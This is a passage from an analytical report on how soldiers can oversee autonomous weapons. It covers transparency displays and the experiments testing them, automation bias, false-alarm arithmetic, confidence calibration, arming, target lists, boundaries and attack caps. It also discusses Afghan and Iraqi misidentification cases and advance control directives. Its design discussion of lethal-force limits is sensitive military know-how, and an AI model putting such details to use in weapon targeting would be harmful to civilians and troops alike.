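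| Sensing and target | What the weapon has detected, what it has classified it as, and what it will attack | The operator does not know that an attack on the wrong object has begun | The operator approves an attack on a truck, but a bus has since pulled in front of it |
| Reasons and confidence | Which features matched the target profile, and how likely the match is to be right | The operator can say yes or no but cannot check anything | The operator trusts an identification from before the vehicle passed behind a building |

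A screen may show "safe" because the operator pressed a button marked safe, or because the weapon has measured its firing circuit and detected no power. Anyone about to walk in front of the gun needs a display based on that measurement.

Operators can mistake an equipment failure for information, as the Gettysburg's crew did. A display that distinguished "no friendly signal" from "receiver not working" would have removed the ambiguity.

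Old position reports are misleading too. If a drone flying at 30 m/s last reported 10 seconds ago, it may be 300 m from its icon on the map. To show this uncertainty, the map should have a circle around the last known position, with a radius that grows by 30 m every second, and the age of the report beside it.

Each report the weapon sends is a radio transmission that the enemy may detect. The AI Molniya sends none, so its crew can check it before launch but can only guess at its state afterwards. A weapon with a radio could transmit a short burst only when it changes mode or picks a target, but the crew would not know between bursts whether it was still working.

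People can still miss or misread correct data, as the Vincennes crew did with the airliner's altitude, so it matters where the information appears. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* describes a test on TAKX, a relative of the ATAK map application that the surveyed soldiers wanted to keep using. The map showed targets that software had identified and the probability that each identification was right. Users understood the situation better when the probabilities stayed on the map as labels than when they had to hover over a dot to read them, though only a few people took part.

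The hardest information to provide is why the weapon identified something as a target. A munition that compares radar pulses with a stored profile can list the features that matched, but a neural network that recognises vehicles in video has no such list. Engineers often substitute a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the result, which may show that a vehicle's turret mattered but not how.

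### A model of what to disclose

Researchers call this kind of disclosure transparency. Their best-known scheme is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. An "agent" here is a robot or program that pursues a goal with some independence. The model builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, comprehends it, and projects what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out what the agent should disclose to support each of these:

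- Level 1, for perception: its current state, goals and plan.
- Level 2, for comprehension: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3, for projection: what it predicts will happen, the chance of success, and how uncertain the prediction is.

At level 1, the operator's display might show that a loitering munition is tracking a vehicle and will dive in 20 seconds. Level 2 would add that the vehicle's radar signal matches the profile and that the vehicle is inside the permitted area. Level 3 would add the probability that the match is correct and a warning that another vehicle will be within the blast range when the munition strikes. A forecast gives the operator more time than a report of something that has already happened, though the surveyed soldiers did not explicitly ask for forecasts.

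The 2018 paper extends the model so that information flows both ways. If an operator sees that a plan depends on three constraints and knows from an intelligence report that one no longer applies, the operator can tell the agent to drop it. A robot can also display what it has inferred about the people around it. If an armed robot's screen shows the squad as halted while the squad is advancing, the soldiers can see the error before they walk into the robot's line of fire.

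### What happens when people see more

Most experiments on the model use students and simulated missions without weapons. In the best-known one, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants managed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and a backup. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one with basic information about the plans, one with reasons added, and one with predictions and uncertainty as well. In each block, the agent was wrong on three of the eight missions because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent.

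The more the agent disclosed, the better participants chose between its plans and the more they trusted it. Their response time and workload did not rise. Disclosure probably helped partly because the agent's errors came from not knowing something, so a list of what it had considered showed the operator what it had left out. If a weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, however, its list of reasons may look complete.

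Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and showed uncertainty separately from the other predictions. Participants again did best with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but they took longer to respond. Of these experiments, the closest to an attack is one by Helldin and colleagues, cited in the 2018 paper, in which participants classified targets with the help of an automatic classifier. Information about the sensor's accuracy and uncertainty improved their classifications but slowed them down and added to their workload.

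Small differences in wording can matter. In an experiment described in the 2018 paper, a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes to people who were guiding a convoy of robots and had several other jobs to do. They were less likely to accept bad suggestions when the program gave a short reason, such as dense fog ahead. This benefit disappeared when the program also stated how old the information was ("1 hour"). The researchers suspect that participants did not know how to interpret the number. Soldiers who see the age of a position report on a map would need training in what it implies.

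#### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Overriding a machine means rejecting its choice, so what people do when the machine is wrong matters more than their overall score in these experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports the two separately. Each of the 131 students completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds on each to choose between two unmanned vehicles. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. On half the missions, the screen also showed how the program had scored each vehicle.

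With the detailed display, students accepted correct advice about 91% of the time, compared with about 86% on the plain display. They rejected wrong advice about as often on both (73% versus 72%), even though the detailed display made the program's mistakes visible, for instance by leaving out the symbol for a factor it had missed. Overall, students using the detailed display chose correctly on about 86.5% of missions instead of 82.5%, made their correct decisions a second faster, and reported slightly less workload.

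*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a pooled analysis of six of the group's experiments. Detail helped people accept good advice and made them more inclined to agree in general, but it did not reliably help them reject bad advice. This is useful to an army that wants its operators to use a good weapon more, but it gives little support to the hope that showing reasons on a screen will help an operator stop a wrong attack.

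Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested a task closer to naval combat. Online participants steered a ship on a radar-like screen and had to find which of six other ships was stalking them. People manage this only about half the time unaided. An imperfect aid that highlighted the most likely ship made them faster and more accurate, but an explanation of why that ship was highlighted made little difference. Participants already had to keep six moving ships in mind and may have had no attention left for reading.

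Reviewers of the wider literature disagree about how much transparency helps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments and found a promising effect on awareness and performance without added workload, although results varied with the task and the display. Rajabiyazdi analysed ten studies statistically and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Both findings can be right if transparency helps in some tasks and has no effect in others.

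#### Military participants

"Black Box Warfare" reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, which Schneier on Security reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (August 2026). The researchers built a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. Participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced this distrust and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

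Reducing distrust helps only when the recommendations deserve trust. If explanations made personnel more willing to approve good and bad strikes alike, the personnel would be repeating the Australian students' pattern with lives at stake. Still, the distrust found among so many serving personnel is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the machine proposes.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets the aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had used with the public in nine countries. The cadets were better than 702 comparable civilians at judging when to follow an algorithm. Military education may explain the difference, but the cadets had also chosen a military career and volunteered for the study, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of education. The study also did not test the cadets'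 judgment under attack.

### When half the alarms are wrong

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90% of hostile objects and 90% of harmless ones, the minimum accuracy that soldiers in the Picatinny survey asked for. If it scans 100 objects, 10 of them hostile, it flags 9 of the hostile objects and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The operator gets 18 alarms, and half of them are wrong.

The classifier is as accurate as advertised, but half its alarms are false because harmless objects outnumber hostile ones by nine to one. In general, the odds that an alarm is right equal the ratio of hostile to harmless objects, multiplied by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here they are 10/90 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even odds. The table shows the share of alarms that are right in other settings.

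| Share of objects that are hostile | Classifier right 90% of the time | Classifier right 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |

A weapon that performs well on a test range, where half the objects may be targets, can do badly with the same software in a town, where far fewer are. An operator who knows only that the classifier is "90% accurate" will probably overestimate the chance that an alarm is a real target.

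Some soldiers wanted no errors at all against friendly forces and civilians, but a classifier can guarantee no false alarms only if it never raises an alarm. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match before the weapon flags an object, but it then misses more real targets. If 10% of objects are hostile and the classifier must catch nine in ten of them, it can flag only about one harmless object in 1,000 for 99% of its alarms to be correct.

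A second check helps if it is independent. Suppose an operator who is also right 90% of the time reviews the 18 alarms. On average, the operator approves 8.1 of the hostile objects and 0.9 of the harmless ones, so one approval in ten is wrong, compared with one in two without the review. But an operator who sees the same blurred image as the classifier may well make the same mistake, and automation bias makes the operator even more likely to agree with the classifier.

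*Transparent systems, opaque results* suggests how weak the check can be. Participants steered a ship away from collisions using turn recommendations from a program called Caskade. In the first experiment, they followed 72% of the correct recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones. An operator who accepted true and false alarms at those rates would approve about 6.5 hostile objects and 6.1 harmless ones from the 18 alarms, and 49% of the approvals would still be wrong. Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, so the 68% is a rough figure.

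Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to ignore the system. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that people who trust a machine too little leave its abilities unused and often increase their own workload. For example, a crew that checks every alarm from scratch gains little from the classifier.

### What an honest 75% means

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of the objects that a calibrated classifier labels "75% hostile", three-quarters are hostile. Engineers test this by grouping past predictions by confidence and counting how many in each group were correct.

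In the second Caskade experiment, half of the 56 students saw a confidence figure with each recommendation. On the hardest problems, the program displayed 65–69% and was right 59% of the time. On moderate ones, it displayed 70–74% and was right 73% of the time. On the easiest, it displayed 75–80% and was always right. Students who saw the figures followed the advice about as often as those who did not. The display may be part of the reason, because the program's accuracy varied by 41 points while the confidence it displayed varied by only about 15.

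Calibration on one set of objects does not carry over to another. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a range where half the objects are hostile, and it gives an object a 75% chance of being hostile. The evidence behind that figure is three times as likely to come from a hostile object as from a harmless one. In a village where one object in ten is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, so the object has only a 25% chance of being hostile. The weapon would still display 75% unless someone had adjusted it for the lower share of hostile objects in the village.

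Even if the figure is accurate for the place where the weapon is used, a unit that acts on it must accept some wrong attacks. By the same reasoning as for consent and exception, attacking at 75% makes sense only if a wrong attack does less than three times the harm of letting a real threat go. Few soldiers would say that killing a member of their own platoon is less than three times as bad as missing an enemy truck. At 99%, the limit rises to 99 times the harm.

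Mistakes also accumulate over repeated attacks. A unit that makes ten attacks at 75% confidence has about a 6% chance of getting them all right. It would need about 99.9% confidence in each attack to have a 90% chance of making 100 without a mistake. A 75% threshold would lead to fewer mistakes than this if most targets scored well above it. But if scores were spread evenly between 75% and 100%, one attack in eight would still be wrong, far more than the near-zero error some respondents wanted.

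### Overload and false reassurance

More information takes longer to read. The Australian students needed 10 to 12 seconds for a correct decision, but the drone operator in the earlier example had 4 seconds to judge a target. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also cite experiments in which transparency did not make up for high time pressure or competing tasks, and an operator under fire faces both. A detailed explanation of the weapon's behavior is most useful before launch or while a munition circles, and nearly useless once the munition dives.

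One remedy is to alert the operator only when the mode, the link or the chosen target changes, or when something similar happens, such as a sharp drop in confidence. This suits soldiers who don't want to stare at a screen. But silence could then mean either that nothing has changed or that the weapon can no longer report. A small indicator showing when the last message arrived would help the operator tell which. False alerts also need to be rare, or the crew will learn to dismiss the alerts.

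Another remedy is to keep the screen simple and let operators ask for details. In two experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose on each mission whether to open the detailed display. They opened it on only 41% of missions. They did so more often when a mission looked hard, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no better than when either display was fixed. People seem to look for an explanation when they are puzzled, so an operator who is confidently wrong about a target probably won't ask for one.

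Good evidence from outside the military supports the worry about false reassurance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users liked explanations and looked at them, but accepted the AI's advice as often as before and were no more confident in their decisions. The researchers concluded that users took the explanation as a sign that a reason existed and did not weigh the reason itself. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people probably don't read explanations closely when the advice matches what they already think.

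If explanations reassure people too easily, designers could withhold the recommendation and show only the evidence. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without a recommendation, participants seemed to study the information harder, but they decided more slowly and less accurately. The additional information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

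Displaying uncertainty is a more direct response because it shows the operator when to be suspicious, but it has had mixed results. Half of the students in the 2024 Australian experiment also saw whether the program's confidence was "high" or "somewhat" high, and these labels were accurate: the advice was right 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. Students used the labels, but the gains and losses cancelled out. They rejected 74% of wrong advice given with the lower confidence label and only 64% of wrong advice given with the higher one. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier study of pilots who received advice on icing. Those who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many refused all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

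In an interface test reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), users performed better when the screen showed uncertainty, but found it less usable. An army that asked soldiers which display they preferred might therefore choose the one that leads to worse performance.

The most promising reply is to show operators how the weapon has performed in similar conditions, which surveyed soldiers had asked for. An opinion piece in The Highland County Press argues that a confidence figure should always come with the conditions under which it is valid, and that the system should have less authority to act alone outside those conditions. For a weapon, the screen might read "15 of 20 alarms correct, woodland, rain". This addresses the base-rate problem directly because it shows how often *alarms* were right in similar conditions.

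To compile such a record, someone has to establish what each alarm was, which is difficult after a strike without a video feed. Twenty alarms is also a small sample. If 15 were correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The enemy can also change its camouflage overnight and make the record obsolete. Even a very good record carries a risk, because research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

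## Control over lethal force

Soldiers in the Picatinny survey also wanted some control over the use of lethal force, a request that Mezzacappa's slides list as "lethality control". Neither the slides nor the survey paper defines the term.

In military English, lethality is usually something to increase. The US Army's article on work at Picatinny, *Remote lethality*, uses "integrating lethality" to mean mounting a gun on an unmanned ground vehicle. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, advocates "maximum lethality" and has expressed disdain for "stupid rules of engagement" meant to limit civilian harm. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch replies in the article that an army whose only goal is maximum lethality cannot protect civilians.

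Mezzacappa and colleagues also use "lethality" in the military sense. They report that soldiers expect autonomous weapons to increase lethality, and hope their own research will lead to designs "for increased lethality". Wanting more lethality is compatible with wanting control over it as long as the weapon hits only the enemy. The two aims conflict when a limit prevents the weapon from killing enemy troops, for instance when it doesn't fire on an unidentified truck that turns out to be carrying them.

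"Controlling lethality" has at least five plausible readings.

| What the soldier controls | The question it answers | How engineers build it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision to fire | Who approves each attack? | A trigger or an approval button |
| Arming | When is the weapon able to fire at all? | An arming switch, a delay after launch, or a line on the map |
| Targets | What kinds of things may it attack? | A list of permitted or forbidden classes |
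| Place and time | Where may it attack, and for how long? | A map boundary and a timer |
| Amount of force | How many attacks may it make, and how destructive may each be? | A cap on attacks, a limit on bursts, a choice of warhead |

Respondents who would accept an autonomous weapon only if a human pulled the trigger presumably wanted human control over the decision to fire. For those who would let the AI identify, target and engage by itself, any human control would have to come from limits set beforehand. The questions that prompted the study also covered such limits, including who decides "when, where, and how often" these weapons are used and how much risk of collateral damage is acceptable.

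### How the limits work

On a remotely operated gun, an arming switch typically connects power to the firing circuit, and a separate trigger switch fires the gun. If a fault closes each switch on one mission in 1,000, and the faults are independent, both close on one mission in a million. A single software error that sends both commands would defeat this protection, so the arming switch is best wired separately. A crew can arm the gun once for a phase of a patrol, which takes much less attention than approving every shot.

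Munitions usually arm themselves after launch, once the fuze senses that they are in flight. Software can delay an attack mode in the same way. The ten quadcopters in the test near Bakhmut flew 3 to 5 km over about ten minutes before they began searching for targets, according to HuffPost Greece, which relayed the *New Scientist* interview. The delay protects the unit that launches the drones, but how well it protects them depends on what triggers the search. With a ten-minute timer, a drone with a ground speed of 8 m/s starts searching after 4.8 km. If a headwind slows it to 5 m/s, it starts after 3 km, possibly while it is still over its own side's trenches. Starting the search when the drone crosses a set line on the map solves that problem, but the drone then has to determine its position despite jamming.

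The U.S. Army's *Magic Bullets*, an article on AI in weapons, raises the possibility of a weapon that might not fire when a soldier pulls the trigger, and asks what error rate would make it "safe". If the software recognises real enemies 90% of the time, it blocks one justified shot in ten. The soldier holding the gun bears the consequences, so few soldiers are likely to want this kind of lethality control unless they can switch it off.

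#### Target lists

According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, developers train a drone's vision software on thousands of images until it recognises broad classes such as "military truck" or "person". A target list then determines which classes the weapon attacks. A weapon with a list of permitted targets ignores anything it doesn't recognise, while one with a list of forbidden targets attacks it. An unfamiliar-looking bus is therefore much safer under a list of permitted targets.

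Both kinds of list describe how things look, which is a poor guide to whether they are lawful targets. The category "person", for example, covers a rifleman, a medic and a prisoner. A list also doesn't protect people standing next to a permitted target. The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was looking for propane tanks, according to The Insider, and it killed three people.

#### Boundaries, timers and caps

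Map boundaries and timers reduce the number of outsiders who can wander into an attack. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters the search area every two hours on average, at random moments. The probability that at least one arrives during a search of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/2), which is 15% for a 20-minute search and 63% for a two-hour search. Doubling the area may roughly double the traffic, so a small area and a short search work best together, although they also increase the chance that the weapon finds nothing.

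In the Bakhmut test, the drones were to destroy everything they found, so almost the only control was over where they operated. The test was also limited to ten attacks, though probably not deliberately, because it used ten drones and each destroyed itself when it attacked.

A cap is useful because software repeats its mistakes. A soldier who mistakes a hay wagon for a gun carrier and shoots at it will probably look harder at the next one, but a program that makes this mistake will attack every wagon it meets, and so will every drone running the same program. If the weapon may attack only once before someone checks the result, the mistake is limited to one wagon. The check has to be reliable. After the Bakhmut test, the unit used piloted drones to inspect the area and found what Kokhanovskyy, the manufacturer, described as a couple of soldiers and a truck. Nobody had a recording of the attacks,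 so the unit inferred that its drones had caused the deaths.

#### How much force

The most familiar limit on force is the length of a burst. *Remote lethality* mentions a gun that fires ten rounds per second. An operator who takes one second to release the trigger fires ten rounds too many. A half-second limit would cap each burst at five rounds, however long the operator holds the trigger.

Commanders can also choose a weaker weapon. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula describes making this choice when he commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The Iraqi military had placed anti-aircraft weapons beside sites that the law of war protects, so he ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive. A 225 kg bomb that lands at 250 m/s carries about as much energy as 1.7 kg of TNT, whereas a live bomb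 of that size holds nearly 90 kg of explosive. The inert bomb can wreck a launcher and spare the building next to it, but only if it hits the launcher directly.

A robot with a gun could start with a warning or a single shot and escalate to bursts. Starting this way could protect civilians who misunderstand an order to stop, but it would also give an enemy time to shoot first. A loitering munition offers less choice of force because its crew generally fits the warhead before launch.

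### One patrol under two orders

Suppose a platoon patrols a village and the fields beyond, behind an armed robot that can pick its own targets. The robot detects 20 groups of people or vehicles: 3 enemy, 2 friendly and 15 civilian. Its software labels each group hostile, friendly or unknown.

The software labels two of the enemy groups hostile and the third unknown. It recognises one friendly squad but labels the other unknown because its beacon is broken. It labels 14 of the civilian groups unknown and one, a farmer with a long-handled tool, hostile. Weapons tight lets the robot fire only at the groups labelled hostile, and weapons free also lets it fire at the unknown ones.

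| | Present | Attacked under weapons tight | Attacked under weapons free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy groups | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Friendly groups | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Civilian groups | 15 | 1 | 15 |

Weapons free adds one enemy group to those attacked, but also a friendly squad and 14 groups of civilians. No commander could lawfully give that order here, since neither order suspends the duty to spare civilians. Weapons free makes sense only where almost everything unidentified is hostile, as can happen in a stretch of sky during a missile attack but almost never in a village.

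Now suppose the commander keeps the gun unarmed until the patrol has left the village, where 12 of the civilian groups are. Under weapons free, the robot would then attack seven groups, four of them friends or civilians. If the commander also capped it at two attacks and it met the seven groups in random order, on average more than one of the two attacks would still be on friends or civilians.

Under weapons tight, the limits don't help the farmer if he is working in the fields, where the gun is armed. His tool matches the target list, and he may be the first thing the robot meets. A limit on bursts might let him survive. Otherwise he depends on somebody looking at the picture and recognising a farmer. The robot ignores the third enemy group, which puts the patrol in danger. The commander could let the robot fire by itself at armoured vehicles but have it ask a soldier about everything else,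 which would help with both the farmer and the unrecognised enemy.

### The case for deciding early

People make many of their mistakes when they pull the trigger. CNA (2018), a study by an American organisation that analyses military operations, set out to show this to diplomats who saw human control over the final shot as the main safeguard against autonomous weapons. It found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In those cases, the troops hit their target but were wrong about who it was.

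On 15 May 2011, soldiers at a post in Kunar province saw four people on a ridge near a position the enemy had attacked them from before. The post had come under attack every day of the previous week. The people seemed to be digging, none wore a woman's headscarf, and one appeared to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four.

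Attacks sometimes hit friendly troops too. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in March 2003, controllers told the pilots of A-10 ground-attack aircraft that there were no friendly forces north of a bridge. A company of Marines had already crossed it, and at least ten of them died. CNA attributes 17% of US casualties in the 2003 invasion (19 of 109) to friendly fire.

CNA proposes making decisions earlier, when people have more time. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan did this from 2009. For example, planners studied the normal pattern of life in an area so that troops would be less likely to mistake farm work for an ambush. They also placed snipers in advance so that a unit in trouble would have less need for artillery or bombs. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions or rise in troop casualties.

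Planning helps partly by reducing the number of snap decisions a soldier has to make. Suppose a soldier gets one snap decision in 20 wrong. Over 20 decisions, the chance of at least one mistake is 64%. If planning removes 15 of them, the chance falls to 23%, even though the soldier is no better at making the rest.

The Afghan results are good evidence for careful planning but weaker evidence for letting a machine decide when to fire. The force changed its orders, training and tactics together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from making decisions earlier. And planning in Afghanistan left people fewer decisions to make, whereas with an autonomous weapon, software makes the remaining decisions and has its own error rate.

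CNA warns against trusting equipment too much. A study it cites found that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by manned aircraft. CNA thinks the drones' good cameras and precise weapons made the forces using them complacent, which led to poor targeting procedures. A commander who has drawn a neat boundary on a map could become complacent in the same way.

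#### A directive signed in advance

*Meaningful Human Command*, by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would authorise beforehand, in writing, what a weapon may do while it is out of contact or acting too fast for anyone to follow. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they want or refuse in case they later become unable to decide.

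The directive would describe the weapon, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It would record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and the safety procedures. It would also cover how to recover damaged machines and which records the weapon must keep for later review.

Before signing, the commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down fast events, such as an automatic response to a cyberattack, and speed up slow ones, such as weeks of underwater surveillance, so people could judge each decision at a human pace. The commander would need all the relevant facts. Devitt argues that someone who signs given only selective information is not truly responsible for what follows, just as a misled patient has not truly consented.

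Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine have not been linked to the outcomes that matter, because illnesses take unexpected turns and few conversations cover enough possibilities. She replies that a machine can be limited to a few functions and will keep to the agreement. But the directives failed mostly because circumstances changed, and a machine that sticks rigidly to its instructions makes that problem worse.

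Doctors and usually a relative interpret a patient's directive at the bedside, but nobody can do this for a weapon that is out of contact. The patient also accepts risks to their own body, while the commander accepts risks on behalf of strangers. Devitt answers that commanders risk prosecution and lasting guilt, but this doesn't give those strangers a say in the decision.

A directive would still be better than what many units have now, which may be little more than a map and a launch order. Someone would have to write down the target list, the boundary and the cap beforehand, and investigators could compare the outcome of the mission with what the commander had approved.

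### What a commander cannot foresee

"A combatant can surrender or be wounded and therefore be protected from attack," said Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's work on arms and the conduct of hostilities, in remarks that Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes. He added that civilians can enter the area, and that the weapon may meet a situation nobody anticipated. To get from these facts to the conclusion that a person must be present when the weapon fires, the argument needs four premises:

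1. A lawful target can become unlawful after the commander sets the limits.
2. The commander cannot know beforehand when this will happen.
3. The weapon cannot recognise the change by itself.
4. A person watching at that moment would recognise it and hold fire.

Where people are concerned, the law settles the point about changing targets, because it protects a fighter who surrenders, whatever the directive allows. A radar or a missile in flight cannot surrender, though civilians may still come near it.

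Commanders can foresee what kinds of change might happen, but not when, so they can use the weapon where such changes are rare. CNA recommends starting with easy settings, such as underwater and air defence, and moving to harder ones only as experience grows. This works well for civilians, who are unlikely to arrive if the weapon is limited to a small area and a short time. It helps much less with surrender, because fighters are most likely to surrender while they are under attack, and an attack is what the directive has authorised.

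Experiments can test whether a weapon recognises a surrender. Developers could film a thousand people surrendering, lying wounded or taking cover, in bad light and from a drone's angle, and measure how often the software tells them apart. Raised hands are probably fairly easy to recognise, but a wounded man and a sniper who are both lying still may look identical for minutes. Software that holds fire at raised hands would also tempt some fighters to fake a surrender, which is a war crime but has happened in many wars. An army would have to repeat the trial for every weapon and every major update, because a result for one program would not show how well another performs.

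Heller (2023) argues that critics who reject autonomous weapons because they aren't human have in mind an idealised human who perceives the world accurately and reasons well. CNA's cases support him, including the one in Kunar, where the girls died even though a person was watching.

But one of CNA's cases shows what a person can add. In February 2010, in Uruzgan province, the crew of a Predator drone followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and took them for enemy forces. Analysts watching the video told the crew that children were present, but the ground force that had to decide on the attack never heard this. Helicopters opened fire. Then the pilots saw people run from the vehicles in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women wear. No planner had listed such clothing as a reason to cease fire, but the pilots understood what it meant, stopped firing and reported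 possible civilian casualties. Twenty-three civilians had been killed or wounded by then, and the number would probably have been higher if the pilots had carried on.

### Twenty hours into a firefight

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is a first-hand account of a wrong decision to fire. In August 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. They had been fighting for 20 hours and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio calls indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire.

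They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that it had been his decision and his responsibility.

Ramos had several sources that all agreed, but the sources on that ridge were probably not independent. Three independent sources that are each wrong one time in five are all wrong together less than one time in 100. Men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in, however, are more likely to see the enemy when something moves. A machine given the same intercepts and sightings might well have agreed with them. It would have helped only if it had added new information, such as the exact positions of the other Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

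He nevertheless wants a person to decide in close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace. In a ruined street, he argues, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He says a pattern-matching program lacks the understanding of people needed to tell which.

His own story does not show that people are good at this, because he was wrong despite being an experienced leader with elite troops and air support. It fits the opposing argument at least as well. Deptula points out that software does not suffer from lack of sleep, stress or hunger, and a platoon 20 hours into a firefight is probably suffering badly from all three. But he describes what well-designed weapons could do, not what any weapon has done in such a place. CNA recommends comparing how often autonomous and ordinary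 weapons hit the wrong people. Without that comparison for close combat, neither man can show that his side makes fewer mistakes.

Deptula's best argument may be about fear rather than fatigue. The soldiers in Kunar fired because they thought they were about to be attacked. A robot alone on a ridge can wait until somebody shoots at it, since the army loses only a machine if it waits too long. This advantage mostly disappears when the robot is protecting a patrol, because waiting then puts soldiers at risk.

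Ramos's argument about responsibility is stronger. It was clear afterwards who had decided, and he could explain what he had known. A commander who signs a directive can take responsibility for the limits it sets, but cannot explain why the weapon chose one figure in a field rather than another.

### Which decisions need a person at the shot

A soldier who wants to decide on each attack must be available when it happens, with a view of the scene, a working link to the weapon and enough time to decide. The other controls can mostly be set in advance.

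Arming requires a person only while the weapon is close to its own side, where someone on the spot can see whether the way is clear. Boundaries and timers require nobody once the weapon is on its way. A cap on attacks requires a person to check the result between attacks and allow more, which is easier than deciding in the last seconds of a dive.

A target list is enough on its own for things that are military wherever they are, such as radars, missiles and warships, as long as few civilians are nearby. For people, and for trucks and buildings that are lawful targets only while the enemy uses them, someone also has to look shortly before the attack, because the facts that matter may be only seconds old. The amount of force needs a late check too. A commander can choose a small warhead days earlier, but even that may still be too much if civilians are beside the target when it arrives.

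The person who checks a target will sometimes be wrong, as Ramos was, and software that flags contradictions can help. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, warns that human approval can become a formality once there are more targets than any operator can review. Limits set in advance can keep most of the doubtful targets from reaching the operator. In the patrol example, arming the gun only beyond the village cuts the groups that need a human decision from 20 to at most 8, and the farmer is one of them.

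## When control becomes a burden

Soldiers in the Picatinny survey wanted to control lethality, but not if the control was burdensome. A commander could reply that they are asking for two things that exclude each other:

1. Soldiers want control over when the weapon kills, and whom.
2. Every act of control takes somebody's time and attention.
3. Time and attention are scarce in combat.
4. So the more control soldiers have, the slower or more exposed their unit becomes.

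The argument clearly holds for a soldier who has to stop shooting to answer a tablet. As a general claim, it is weaker because it relies on the assumptions that a weapon nobody controls needs no attention and that soldiers want the same amount of control however busy they are. It also leaves out how much attention the decisions take. A squad that can spare 15 seconds an hour may not be able to spare 15 seconds a minute.

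### How researchers measure workload

Workload is the time and attention a task takes from the person doing it. The most common measure is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Mezzacappa lists for the laboratory's crew studies. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also pick the item that added more to the workload from each of the 15 possible pairs of these six items. An item's weight is the number of times they picked it, and the weighted average of the ratings gives a score from 0 to 100.

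A single workload score can hide a short peak. If an operator's workload is 30 for 55 minutes and 90 for the other five, the average over the hour is only 35, but those five minutes may be when the weapon picks the wrong target. Operators who rate their workload from memory can also score it too high, because people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moments.

Researchers can ask during the task instead of relying on memory, but answering adds to the work. They can also use sensors to record heart rate, breathing and speech without interrupting anyone, but heart rate rises with fear as well as effort.

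### Watching is work too

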